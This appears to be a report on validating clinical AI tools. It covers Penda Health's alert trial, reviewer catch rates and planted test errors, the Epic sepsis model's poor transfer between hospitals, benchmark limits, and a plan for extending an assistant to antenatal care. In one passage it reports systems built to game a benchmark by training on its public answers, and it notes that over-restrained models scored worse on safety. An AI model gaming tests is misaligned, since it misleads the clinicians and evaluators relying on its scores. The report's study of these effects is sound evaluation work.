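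Red alerts alone made little difference at first. In the first month, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the tool ran without showing its alerts. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached its clinicians, and showed each of them how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards.

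A largely separate team ran the later randomised trial. Researchers at the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust programme in Kenya and the University of Birmingham led it, and some Penda staff were co-authors. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days.

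Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction because the two groups of clinicians saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. The tool improved the quality of recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. A large effect on short-term outcomes now looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

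An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it justified in just 28% of cases. These clinicians gave too little weight to good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

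### What carries over to a review queue

Penda's tool checks the clinician's decisions, whereas a clinician in a review queue checks the tool's. If a Penda clinician ignores a good red alert, the patient gets the care she would have had without the AI, but if the network's reviewer misses a bad proposal, the patient gets the treatment the AI suggested. The Penda clinician has also examined the patient and formed a view before the alert arrives, while the reviewer may start with the assistant's answer and never see the patient. So neither the fall in errors at Penda nor the lack of harm from its alerts is evidence that reviewers will catch the assistant's mistakes.

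Penda's practical lessons apply better here. Penda found that too many red alerts led clinicians to ignore them, and that advice was awkward to act on when it arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient. A review queue can have both problems. Penda discovered that many clinicians were ignoring red alerts by tracking what they did after each one. The network should similarly record whether a reviewer opened the laboratory results before approving a dose.

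A green tick means only that the tool gave no warning, and a reviewer shouldn't treat that as a reason to approve either. When AI Consult's final rating for treatment was green, the independent physicians still found a treatment error in about a third of visits. The true figure is uncertain because they often disagreed about what counted as an error. But the tool ran on GPT-4o, the model that Lopez and colleagues found easiest to steer, and it read the clinician's own notes, so a mistaken diagnosis in those notes may sometimes have misled it.

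The network could use Penda's arrangement alongside its queue. If a clinician writes a prescription herself, the assistant's warning about a missing potassium result may prevent harm, and it only distracts her a little if it is wrong.

### How much review the network can afford

Reviewing 3,100 outputs a month at 3 minutes each takes about 155 hours, roughly one clinician's full working time. If 2% of the outputs (62 a month) are harmful and reviewers catch 70% of those, they stop about 43, and about 19 still reach patients.

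Both percentages are assumptions, and the catch rate could be much lower. The first two rates in the table come from the dermatology study and describe physicians who had already found the right answer themselves, so a reviewer who starts from the assistant's answer might do worse.

| Share of harmful outputs caught | Where the figure comes from | Harmful outputs that reach patients each month |
|---|---|---|
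| 35% | Dermatologists who thought a citation supported the AI's wrong answer | 40 |
| 65% | All dermatologists facing a wrong AI answer | 22 |
| 70% | The network's assumption | 19 |
| 90% | An optimistic target | 6 |

A reviewer working at this pace handles 20 outputs an hour and meets a harmful one about every two and a half hours, whereas half of the altered set in the trial in Pakistan was wrong. It is hard to stay alert for harmful outputs when they are so rare, and a reviewer who has just approved 49 sound proposals has some reason to expect the 50th to be sound too.

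By the same calculation, halving the share of harmful proposals would do far more than eliminating the gate's misrouting. It would cut the number reaching patients from 19 to about 9 at the same catch rate. The network might achieve this by blocking the two or three kinds of proposal that go wrong most often. Misrouting adds 350 unnecessary reviews a month, and removing them would save about 17 hours, or only 23 seconds for each remaining review.

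When queues are slow, people are tempted to shorten reviews. Cutting each review to 90 seconds would reduce the work from 155 hours to 78, and the dashboard would show the same number of approvals. More harmful outputs would probably reach patients, but nobody would notice without measuring the catch rate.

### Remedies and their evidence

**Committing to a judgement first.** The reviewer sees the patient's data, records what she would do, and only then sees the proposal. She can then compare the proposal with her own judgement, and the network has a record of her independent opinion. Reviewers can still defer to a wrong AI. The dermatologists all answered first and still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the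 AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. The network should ask for a prior judgement where errors would be most serious. At an extra 5 minutes each, doing this for 400 proposals a month would add about 33 hours.

**Warning cues** have the most direct evidence of the group. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians each saw six cases, three of them with errors in the AI's recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Like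 any judge model, the three rating models could also share the assistant's blind spots, and the light would then be green for errors they all miss.

**Seeded test errors.** The network adds known errors to the queue and counts how many the reviewers stop. None of the trials above tested whether seeding errors improves review, although several used inserted errors to measure it. This is the most practical way for the network to replace its assumed 70% figure with a measured one. If reviewers catch 21 of 30 seeded errors in a month, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 50% and 85%. After three months at the same rate, the range narrows to about 60% to 80%. The errors should involve invented patients, and the software must prevent an approved test item from becoming a prescription. Reviewers should know about the programme, but not which items belong to it.

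If two reviewers each independently caught 70% of harmful outputs, together they would miss only 9%, and the number reaching patients would fall from 19 to about 6. Adding the second reviewer would double the work to 310 hours. The two are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same fluent explanation can persuade both of them. If the second reviewer caught only 40% of what the first had missed, about 11 harmful outputs would still reach patients. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second should help. The network can probably staff second reviews only for a short list of cases, such as new drugs for patients with kidney disease.

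A senior clinician re-examines a sample of approved outputs. This can reveal patterns and may allow someone to call a patient before much harm is done, but it comes too late to be the main safeguard. As with outputs the gate releases without review, a small random sample will often miss the rare harmful ones, so the clinician should focus on risky drugs and on approvals that took only a few seconds.

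**Specialist reviewers.** *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. The mammography study found a similar pattern by experience, and the pathologists rarely adopted wrong predictions. These studies involved different tasks and tools, so they can't show how much the network would gain by replacing generalist reviewers with specialists. The dermatologists show that specialists can still be misled in their own field. Still, it is hard to make up for a reviewer's lack of specialist knowledge in other ways. A family physician who doesn't know which blood pressure drugs harm a fetus won't catch a recommendation for one by spending ten minutes on it, and neither will a second family physician with the same gap. The gate should send each output to someone who treats that kind of patient, and hold it if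 nobody suitable is on duty.

The network should start with two modest steps. It should plant test errors in proposals to measure what share of them reviewers catch, and set routing rules that match reviewers to cases. It can then give extra reviewer time to the kinds of proposal where reviewers miss the test errors.

### When the AI outperforms the reviewer

Some physicians argue that clinician review will soon add little or even do harm. According to Medical Economics, a JAMA essay argues that when AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two working together. On this view, a reviewer who changes the AI's answer is more likely to make it worse than better.

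There is evidence for this. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 physicians to write treatment strategies for difficult cases. Physicians averaged 53 out of 100 without help and 66 with the AI system. The AI's strategies, written in the same format, scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it. Further evidence comes from Penda, where clinicians often failed to follow advice that the expert panel thought sound.

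The lung cancer result is weaker evidence against clinician review than it appears. Experts wrote the scoring rules, but three language models applied them, and some of the authors work for the technology company Medlinker. The score measures how fully a written plan covers the required points, so a physician may lose marks for leaving out something she would do routinely. More importantly, writing a complete plan is a different task from stopping a dangerous one. A reviewer who writes worse plans than the AI can still be useful if she catches some of its errors and doesn't reject too many sound proposals.

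A reviewer can also pick up the phone and ask about something missing from the record, such as a late period.

Still, part of the argument holds even with better reviewers. Suppose the network's reviewers stop 43 harmful proposals a month but also refuse 5% of the sound ones, about 150. For a change in lisinopril, those patients usually wait a few days for a second look, and preventing 43 harmful changes justifies that wait. If a better assistant produced harmful proposals only 0.1% of the time, the same reviewers would stop about two a month and still delay about 150 sound ones. Review might then do more harm than good, especially where delay is dangerous.

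The network can't judge its own position from a benchmark, because an average score doesn't show how often the assistant is dangerously wrong in the network's clinics. For each line of the policy, it needs a specialist to judge separate samples of approved and refused proposals without knowing which are which. If most of the refusals turn out to be mistaken, the network should first check whether the reviewers had the right data, training and time.

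## Why results do not carry over to a new specialty

After a year, the network knows how often its gate misroutes outputs, how many planted errors its reviewers catch, and which proposals specialists later judge wrong. All of this evidence comes from non-pregnant adults with high blood pressure. The tool needs to be validated again for obstetrics because its good record on thousands of patients depended on conditions in the primary care clinics, and several of those conditions don't hold in obstetrics.

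### The same accuracy with fewer patients who need treatment

Suppose the assistant flags patients who need to start or add a blood pressure drug, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In the hypertension clinics, 20% of patients need such a change at a given visit. The antenatal clinics see every pregnant woman, and only 2% need one.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hypertension clinics (20%) | Antenatal clinics (2%) |
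|---|---|---|
| Need a drug | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| False flags | 80 | 98 |
| Missed | 20 | 2 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or about 16% |

In general, if *p* is the prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The false flags come from patients who don't need a drug, and these patients make up a larger share of those seen at the antenatal clinics. For 69% of flags to be correct there too, the assistant's specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.2%.

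Lower prevalence also means that the assistant misses fewer patients. But a reviewer who finds that five out of six flags are wrong will soon start to dismiss them, much as clinicians at Penda Health ignored red alerts when there were too many.

The network can do this calculation before testing anything if somebody knows roughly how many antenatal patients need treatment. However, the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% in the new clinics, and that a correct flag in one clinic would also be correct in the other.

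### When the right answer changes

Suppose each flag comes with a proposal to prescribe lisinopril, and lisinopril suits every primary care patient who needs a drug. After adjusting for prevalence, the network would expect 18 of the 116 antenatal proposals to be right. But all 116 would be wrong, because lisinopril can harm a fetus.

The 18 proposals that the calculation counts as correct may be the most dangerous, because a reviewer who checks whether the woman needs treatment will find that she does and may approve the drug. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce the number of proposals, but all of them would still be wrong. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a system's answers match a set of reference answers, and the antenatal clinics need a different set.

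Different blood pressure goals cause a similar problem. At a reading of 136/86, a proposal to raise the dose could be right for most adults in primary care but unnecessary for a pregnant woman with chronic hypertension.

The example is deliberately extreme. A current language model that knows a patient is pregnant will probably avoid lisinopril, so the real result should be much better than zero out of 116. But the network can't confirm this from its primary care results, because the approved use excluded pregnant patients.

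### Epic's sepsis model at other hospitals

One of the best-known failures of transfer involved a change of hospital, not specialty. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

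*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. A later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, gives the Michigan results as a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Together, these figures imply that the model flagged almost one in five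 hospitalisations and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

Epic and the hospital had partly measured different things because they defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy may have come from flagging patients whose clinicians already suspected an infection.

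The Epic sepsis model's performance also depended on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. In the external validations cited by *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

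In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all tuned it. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set each one's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

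| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among the encounters analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

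MetroHealth had the lowest prevalence of sepsis, so based on prevalence alone, its alerts should have been the least reliable. If Michigan's specificity of 83% had held there, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. The actual figure was 20%, because the model was better at recognising patients without sepsis at MetroHealth than at Michigan. A committee that adjusted Michigan's results only for prevalence would have underestimated the share of correct alerts by a factor of about three, and the same method could just as easily overestimate it elsewhere.

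Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital, often in people who are already very ill. The two sites made up only of large referral hospitals, Michigan and Oregon, had the lower AUCs.

The same score also meant different things at different hospitals. With these thresholds, a score of 30 would have triggered an alert at Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or overwhelm its wards with alerts.

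The last row shows the effect of missing records. Epic advises against relying on the score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30.1% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, so the model could not have given reliable warnings for them. At Emory, the figure was 9.8%. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood, and better software wouldn't change that.

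The network could have the same problem in obstetrics. If the antenatal clinics keep home readings on paper and record the length of the pregnancy in another program, the assistant will have less information about those patients, and both the assistant and its reviewers may fail to detect what is missing.

This newer study can't show how well the second version works without tuning. The researchers also identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt, so the alerts may have made the model look more accurate. Epic fitted this prediction model to particular hospitals' patients, whereas a language model has learned from text about nearly every branch of medicine. A language model's knowledge therefore probably carries over better, but the model still depends on local records.

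*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools also had lower and more variable AUCs in independent studies than in the company's own figures.

### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

Even if the assistant's accuracy and the right answers stayed the same, the best threshold could change. Suppose the network can raise the flag's sensitivity from 90% to 98% by letting its specificity fall from 90% to 70%. In the hypertension clinics, this would catch 16 more patients per 1,000 and add 160 false flags. The change is worth making if missing a patient is more than 10 times as bad as a false flag.

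In the antenatal clinics, the same change would catch only 1.6 more patients per 1,000 and add 196 false flags. It is worth making there only if a miss is more than about 120 times as bad as a false flag. A miss could be that bad, because severe high blood pressure in pregnancy can cause a stroke or kill the baby, while a false flag may take a midwife a few minutes. The obstetric lead has to make that judgement, because nobody in primary care has had to weigh those two outcomes.

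A more cautious assistant is not always safer. In the first version of their benchmark, from December 2025, Wu and colleagues measured restraint, the tendency to avoid recommendations of doubtful value. Models with moderate restraint scored best on safety, and very restrained models did worse. When the researchers prompted models to hold back less, GPT-5, which had been relatively restrained, became safer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been less restrained, became less safe.

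### Different people at the keyboard

Midwives would be among the assistant's new users in the antenatal clinics, and the network may one day want to offer it to patients. The clearest evidence that results depend on the user comes from a trial with members of the public, cited by Gringras. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

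When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, and chose the right course of action about as often.

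The transcripts help explain where users lost the benefit of the models' knowledge. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct.

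Small differences in wording could also be dangerous. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave too much weight to the word "pre-eclampsia", a dangerous condition in pregnancy, although it wasn't central to the scenario.

Two tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario that fewer than 20% of its users got right. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, but these simulated users did better than the real users, and their results were only weakly related to the real users' results.

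The three models are now old, and the participants were acting out scenarios rather than describing their own symptoms. Newer models may ask better questions, and midwives would give better descriptions than most of the public. Still, with the same models and cases, putting a person between them cut success at naming a condition by more than half. So neither the network's results with physicians and nurse practitioners nor a test with simulated midwives can show how well real midwives will do.

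### Exam questions and clinical work

Exam results do not establish that a model is ready for every specialty, though developers often cite them as evidence that it is. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang et al., 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks, of which 21 tested knowledge, 15 tested something closer to practice and 3 combined the two. Leading models scored 84–90% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 45–69% on the practice benchmarks and 40–50% on safety assessments.

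The gap is real, but these figures don't measure it precisely. Gong and colleagues couldn't pool the results because the benchmarks score different things. Exams are scored by the number of correct choices, while answers on HealthBench, one of the practice benchmarks, are written and graded against physicians' criteria, so a score of 60% on one isn't necessarily worse than 85% on the other. Ten of the 39 benchmarks reported too little about their methods for a full assessment, and the search ended in August 2025, so the review doesn't cover models released in 2026.

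Gong and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% when models read a written case to 62.7% when they had to get the information through a conversation. The writer of a case has already chosen the facts that matter, but in a clinic someone still has to find them. Gong and colleagues also cite a review of 761 evaluations of language models, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

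Exam scores are also a poor guide to which model gives safer advice. In their December 2025 version, Wu and colleagues compared 31 models and found no significant correlation between safety and scores on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions. Scores on two general tests correlated with safety at 0.61 and 0.64, but each accounts for only about 40% of the variation in safety. No outside test predicted how completely a model covered the necessary actions.

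Tests become less useful once their questions are public. Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private. They built two systems to exploit the public cases, one by adding the expert answers to its prompt and the other by training on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the main comparison showed this pattern, but the network still has good reason to keep some of its own test cases from the developer.

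Exams are still useful as a quick first test. Ye and colleagues recommend them for finding large gaps in knowledge, mainly in tools that explain or organise information. If the assistant failed an obstetrics exam, the network could turn down the request that day. A pass would only show that further testing is worthwhile.

### Harm across ten specialties

The benchmark by Wu and colleagues is among the broadest tests of harmful advice, but it doesn't cover obstetrics or paediatrics. Its 100 cases include ten each from allergy, cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology, gastroenterology, haematology, infectious diseases, nephrology, neurology and pulmonology.

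The best system could have a serious weakness in one specialty despite its low average rate of potentially severe harm (2.9%). Because each specialty counts equally, a system with a rate of 29% in one specialty and zero in the other nine would also average 2.9%. Ten cases are also too few to judge a specialty separately, since a system that made no severe errors in ten cases could still have a true rate of about 26%. The benchmark can help a hospital rule out the worst systems, but it can't identify the specialties in which a good system performs poorly.

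The selection of cases also removed some of the variation that a new clinic would bring. Three physicians chose 149 sufficiently detailed candidate cases from Stanford consultations, and a case stayed in only if every specialist who reviewed it approved. The team made small changes to 61% of the cases to fill in missing details or avoid institution-specific practices. These steps make the benchmark fairer, but a hospital's patients arrive with details missing, and its clinicians follow local practices.

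Results can also fail to carry over between groups of patients within one specialty. A text-only benchmark, even one that includes dermatology, can't show whether a system recognises a rash equally well on dark and light skin. An adult dose is a poor guide to a child's, which usually depends on weight. Gong and colleagues found non-English content in 18 of the 39 benchmarks, but good results in Spanish would be weak evidence of how well a system works for a hospital's Somali-speaking patients. Researchers often exclude pregnant patients, as they did in the Boston study of AMIE.

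In their 2026 sepsis study, which covered only adults, Wong and colleagues checked the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no sign that any group was at a further disadvantage.

Testing for a particular population can mean writing new cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases from Kenya. Physicians who didn't know who had written each answer rated its accuracy and whether it suited the setting. An answer that would be correct in Boston could be useless in a rural clinic that can't provide the scan it relies on.

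### How much confidence should carry over

The head of obstetrics still has a good argument, because general language models have improved in many specialties at once. A model that does well in one specialty is therefore more likely to do well in another. An assistant that reads laboratory results correctly in primary care will probably read them correctly in her clinics too.

The evidence partly supports her. Wu and colleagues found that safety correlated with performance on general tests, which suggests that a model's safety depends partly on general ability. In their first version, the strongest model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten internal medicine physicians working without AI, on cases drawn from all ten specialties. The second Epic model outperformed the first at all four health systems, and its AUCs there were close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

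But a model can outperform its predecessor everywhere and still not be good enough for a particular clinic. At Michigan, 87% of the second Epic model's alerts were false at the threshold that caught 60% of cases. General improvement also helps with some causes of failed transfer much more than others.

| What changes in the antenatal clinics | How much a better model helps | What the network still has to check |
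|---|---|---|
| Fewer patients need a drug | Somewhat, if its specificity is higher | What share of its flags are right |
| Different drugs and goals | A great deal, if it knows the patient is pregnant | Whether its proposals follow obstetric guidelines |
| Different patients | Somewhat | How it does with pre-eclampsia, diabetes or twins |
| Missing or separate records | A little, if it asks for the missing fact | What it does without the pregnancy status or due date |
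| Higher cost of a miss | Not at all | Whether the obstetric lead accepts its rates of misses and false flags |
| Different users | Somewhat, if it asks better questions | How midwives do with it |

The primary care results justify a shorter test in obstetrics. If the software and the record system are the same, a small sample should be enough to confirm that the assistant still copies readings correctly and links to the right passage. The network can then focus mostly on drug proposals, urgent readings and patients whose pregnancy isn't in the record. The first year's errors also show what else to test. For example, if the assistant sometimes relied on old kidney results in primary care, the antenatal test should include records with old kidney results.

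It is less clear how much shorter the test can safely be. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that recommendations for trustworthy clinical AI, including local validation, had advanced faster than evidence about how health systems put them into practice. The network therefore has no tested formula for how many fewer antenatal test cases it needs after a good year in primary care.

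Good results in primary care don't justify skipping a test in antenatal care. From another thousand good results in non-pregnant adults, the network would become more certain about how the assistant performs for that group, but would learn almost nothing about how it behaves when a pregnancy is missing from the record or a midwife words the question differently. The network can test this cheaply and without risk to patients by running a silent trial, in which the assistant processes live antenatal cases while its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care.

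## Validating a new specialty or population

A silent trial is useful only after somebody has decided what the assistant would do in the antenatal clinics and which mistakes would rule it out. The full validation takes six steps, and the network can narrow or stop the expansion at any of them.

| Step | What passes | What happens otherwise | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the new intended use | The software can get every fact that the use depends on | Narrow the use or turn down the request | Governance committee |
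| 2. List the worst errors | Each error has a limit and a test | Outputs that could cause an untested error stay blocked | Obstetric lead |
| 3. Build a reference standard | Obstetric clinicians agree with each other well enough to score the answers | The outputs they can't score stay blocked | Obstetric lead |
| 4. Test on past local cases | Errors stay within the limits, overall and in each named subgroup | Fix the fault and retest on new cases, or block the output | Governance committee |
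| 5. Run a silent trial | The limits hold on live cases, and the data arrive in time | Fix the fault and repeat the trial, or block the output | Governance committee |
| 6. Go live with every output reviewed | Reviewers catch enough planted errors, and the limits still hold | Return to the silent trial | Governance committee, though the obstetric lead can stop use the same day |

The obstetric lead can stop the expansion alone but can't approve it alone, because her own department asked for it.

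Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, recommend a similar core process, in which a hospital first tests the tool on its own past records, then runs a supervised pilot in shadow mode (a silent trial) with thresholds for acceptance and rollback set in advance. The proposal is sensible, but only 9 of the 41 sources in their review are empirical studies, so nobody has tested it as a whole.

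### The new intended use

A scope such as "use the assistant in the antenatal clinics" is too broad to test. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) treats "for clinicians in the ambulatory setting" as a warning sign for the same reason. The network's draft is narrower and covers obstetricians and midwives using the assistant at routine antenatal visits for pregnant adults with diagnosed chronic hypertension. It excludes labour, the weeks after birth, suspected pre-eclampsia and any blood pressure reading of 160/110 or above.

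Each exclusion saves the network a test only if the gate can enforce it. Software can easily recognise a blood pressure reading of 160/110, but suspected pre-eclampsia is harder because a midwife may not have recorded the suspicion. The committee therefore replaces that criterion with facts the gate can check, such as protein in the urine, a severe headache or disturbed vision.

The draft also depends on the length of the pregnancy, which the clinics record in a separate program. The committee approves the draft on the condition that the IT department connects the two systems. If that were impossible, the validation would end here, before any obstetrician had worked on it.

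### The worst errors

The obstetric lead then meets a midwife, a pharmacist and a specialist in newborn care to list the ways the assistant could seriously injure a mother or baby. They shouldn't start from the assistant's mistakes in primary care, because the worst obstetric errors may have no equivalent there.

Two of the scenarios from Santangelo and colleagues are useful prompts for validation. In one, a vendor updates a pre-eclampsia prediction tool without notice, the tool misses a woman at high risk, and she never gets preventive aspirin. In the other, a language model drafts a discharge summary that leaves out a high blood pressure reading, so nobody follows up a woman who develops pre-eclampsia after birth. Both errors are omissions, which a reviewer can easily overlook.

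The group gives each error a limit.

| Error | Possible harm | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| A summary leaves out or alters a high reading | Nobody treats the mother | 0.2% |
| The system releases a proposal for an ACE inhibitor or angiotensin receptor blocker | Damage to the baby's kidneys | 0.2% |
| The assistant advises no change for a woman with signs of pre-eclampsia | Seizure or stroke | 1% |
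| A drug proposal contains another serious error, such as labetalol for a woman with asthma | Depends on the drug | 1% |

The limit is above zero because no test could show that the assistant met a limit of zero. The higher limit for other drug errors, 1%, assumes that an obstetric clinician reviews every proposal, and it would be far too high without that review.

### A reference standard from the specialty's own clinicians

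The American Medical Association advises physicians to check that a tool's reference standard, the set of answers used to score it, matches the clinical norms of their specialty. For the network, this means obstetric clinicians write the answers, even though the hypertension lead knows the assistant better.

Some questions have answers that don't depend on opinion. For example, a program can check whether a summary contains every reading in the record. For questions on which specialists disagree, *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide to using AI in pathology, suggests relying on expert consensus, additional tests or, where available, what later happened to the patient.

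A patient's outcome is a poor guide to whether a treatment proposal was right. In *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac (2026) distinguish predicting how a patient will do under the care she gets from predicting how she would do on a different drug. If the assistant proposed labetalol but the patient was given nifedipine and did well, her record doesn't show how she would have done on labetalol.

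The network therefore asks two obstetric clinicians to judge each case without seeing the assistant's answer or each other's. They use only the facts available at the visit and list every acceptable option, since several drugs may be suitable. A third clinician settles disagreements.

### Comparing agreement with agreement

Suppose the assistant's advice on whether to change treatment matches one clinician's in 86% of cases and a second clinician's in 87%. If the two clinicians agree with each other in 88% of cases, the assistant disagrees with them about as often as they disagree with each other, but if they agree in 97%, the assistant is doing badly. The Utah medical board's slides include this comparison for prescription renewals.

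The comparison also depends on which cases the network chooses. Suppose two clinicians review 1,000 ordinary antenatal visits and each would start or change a drug for 20 women, but only 10 women are on both lists. The clinicians agree on 980 visits, or 98%, but they agree on only 10 of the 30 women for whom at least one of them would start or change a drug.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

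κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02², or about 96%, so kappa is only 0.49. If half of the women in the sample needed treatment, chance agreement would be 50%, and 88% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. An assistant that always answered "no change" would agree with a good clinician at 98% of ordinary visits, so the network should include many women who need treatment in its sample.

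An assistant that agrees with obstetricians as often as they agree with each other may still be less safe. When two obstetricians disagree, they may be choosing between two reasonable drugs, whereas the assistant may sometimes choose a dangerous drug. The third clinician should therefore rate the possible harm in each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the assistant.

If the clinicians can't agree on the answer to a question, the network can't score the assistant's answers to it. Those answers stay blocked until the department agrees on a local rule.

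### How many cases the network needs

Suppose the assistant makes a serious error at a true rate of *p*. The chance that *n* independent cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

As in the gate's own test, finding no serious errors in 300 cases rules out only true error rates above 1%, at about 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 0.2%, the network needs 1,500 cases without a serious error. If it finds none in 50 cases, the true rate could still be almost 6%, which would be unacceptable for any error on the obstetric list.

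A test that allows no errors needs fewer cases, but a good system can easily fail it. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.2% would make at least one error in 300 cases about 45% of the time. The network can make the test fairer by using more cases and allowing one or two errors.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed to exclude rates above 1% | Cases needed to exclude rates above 0.2% | Chance that a system with a fifth of the limit passes |
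|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1,500 | 55% |
| 1 | 475 | 2,375 | 75% |
| 2 | 630 | 3,150 | 87% |

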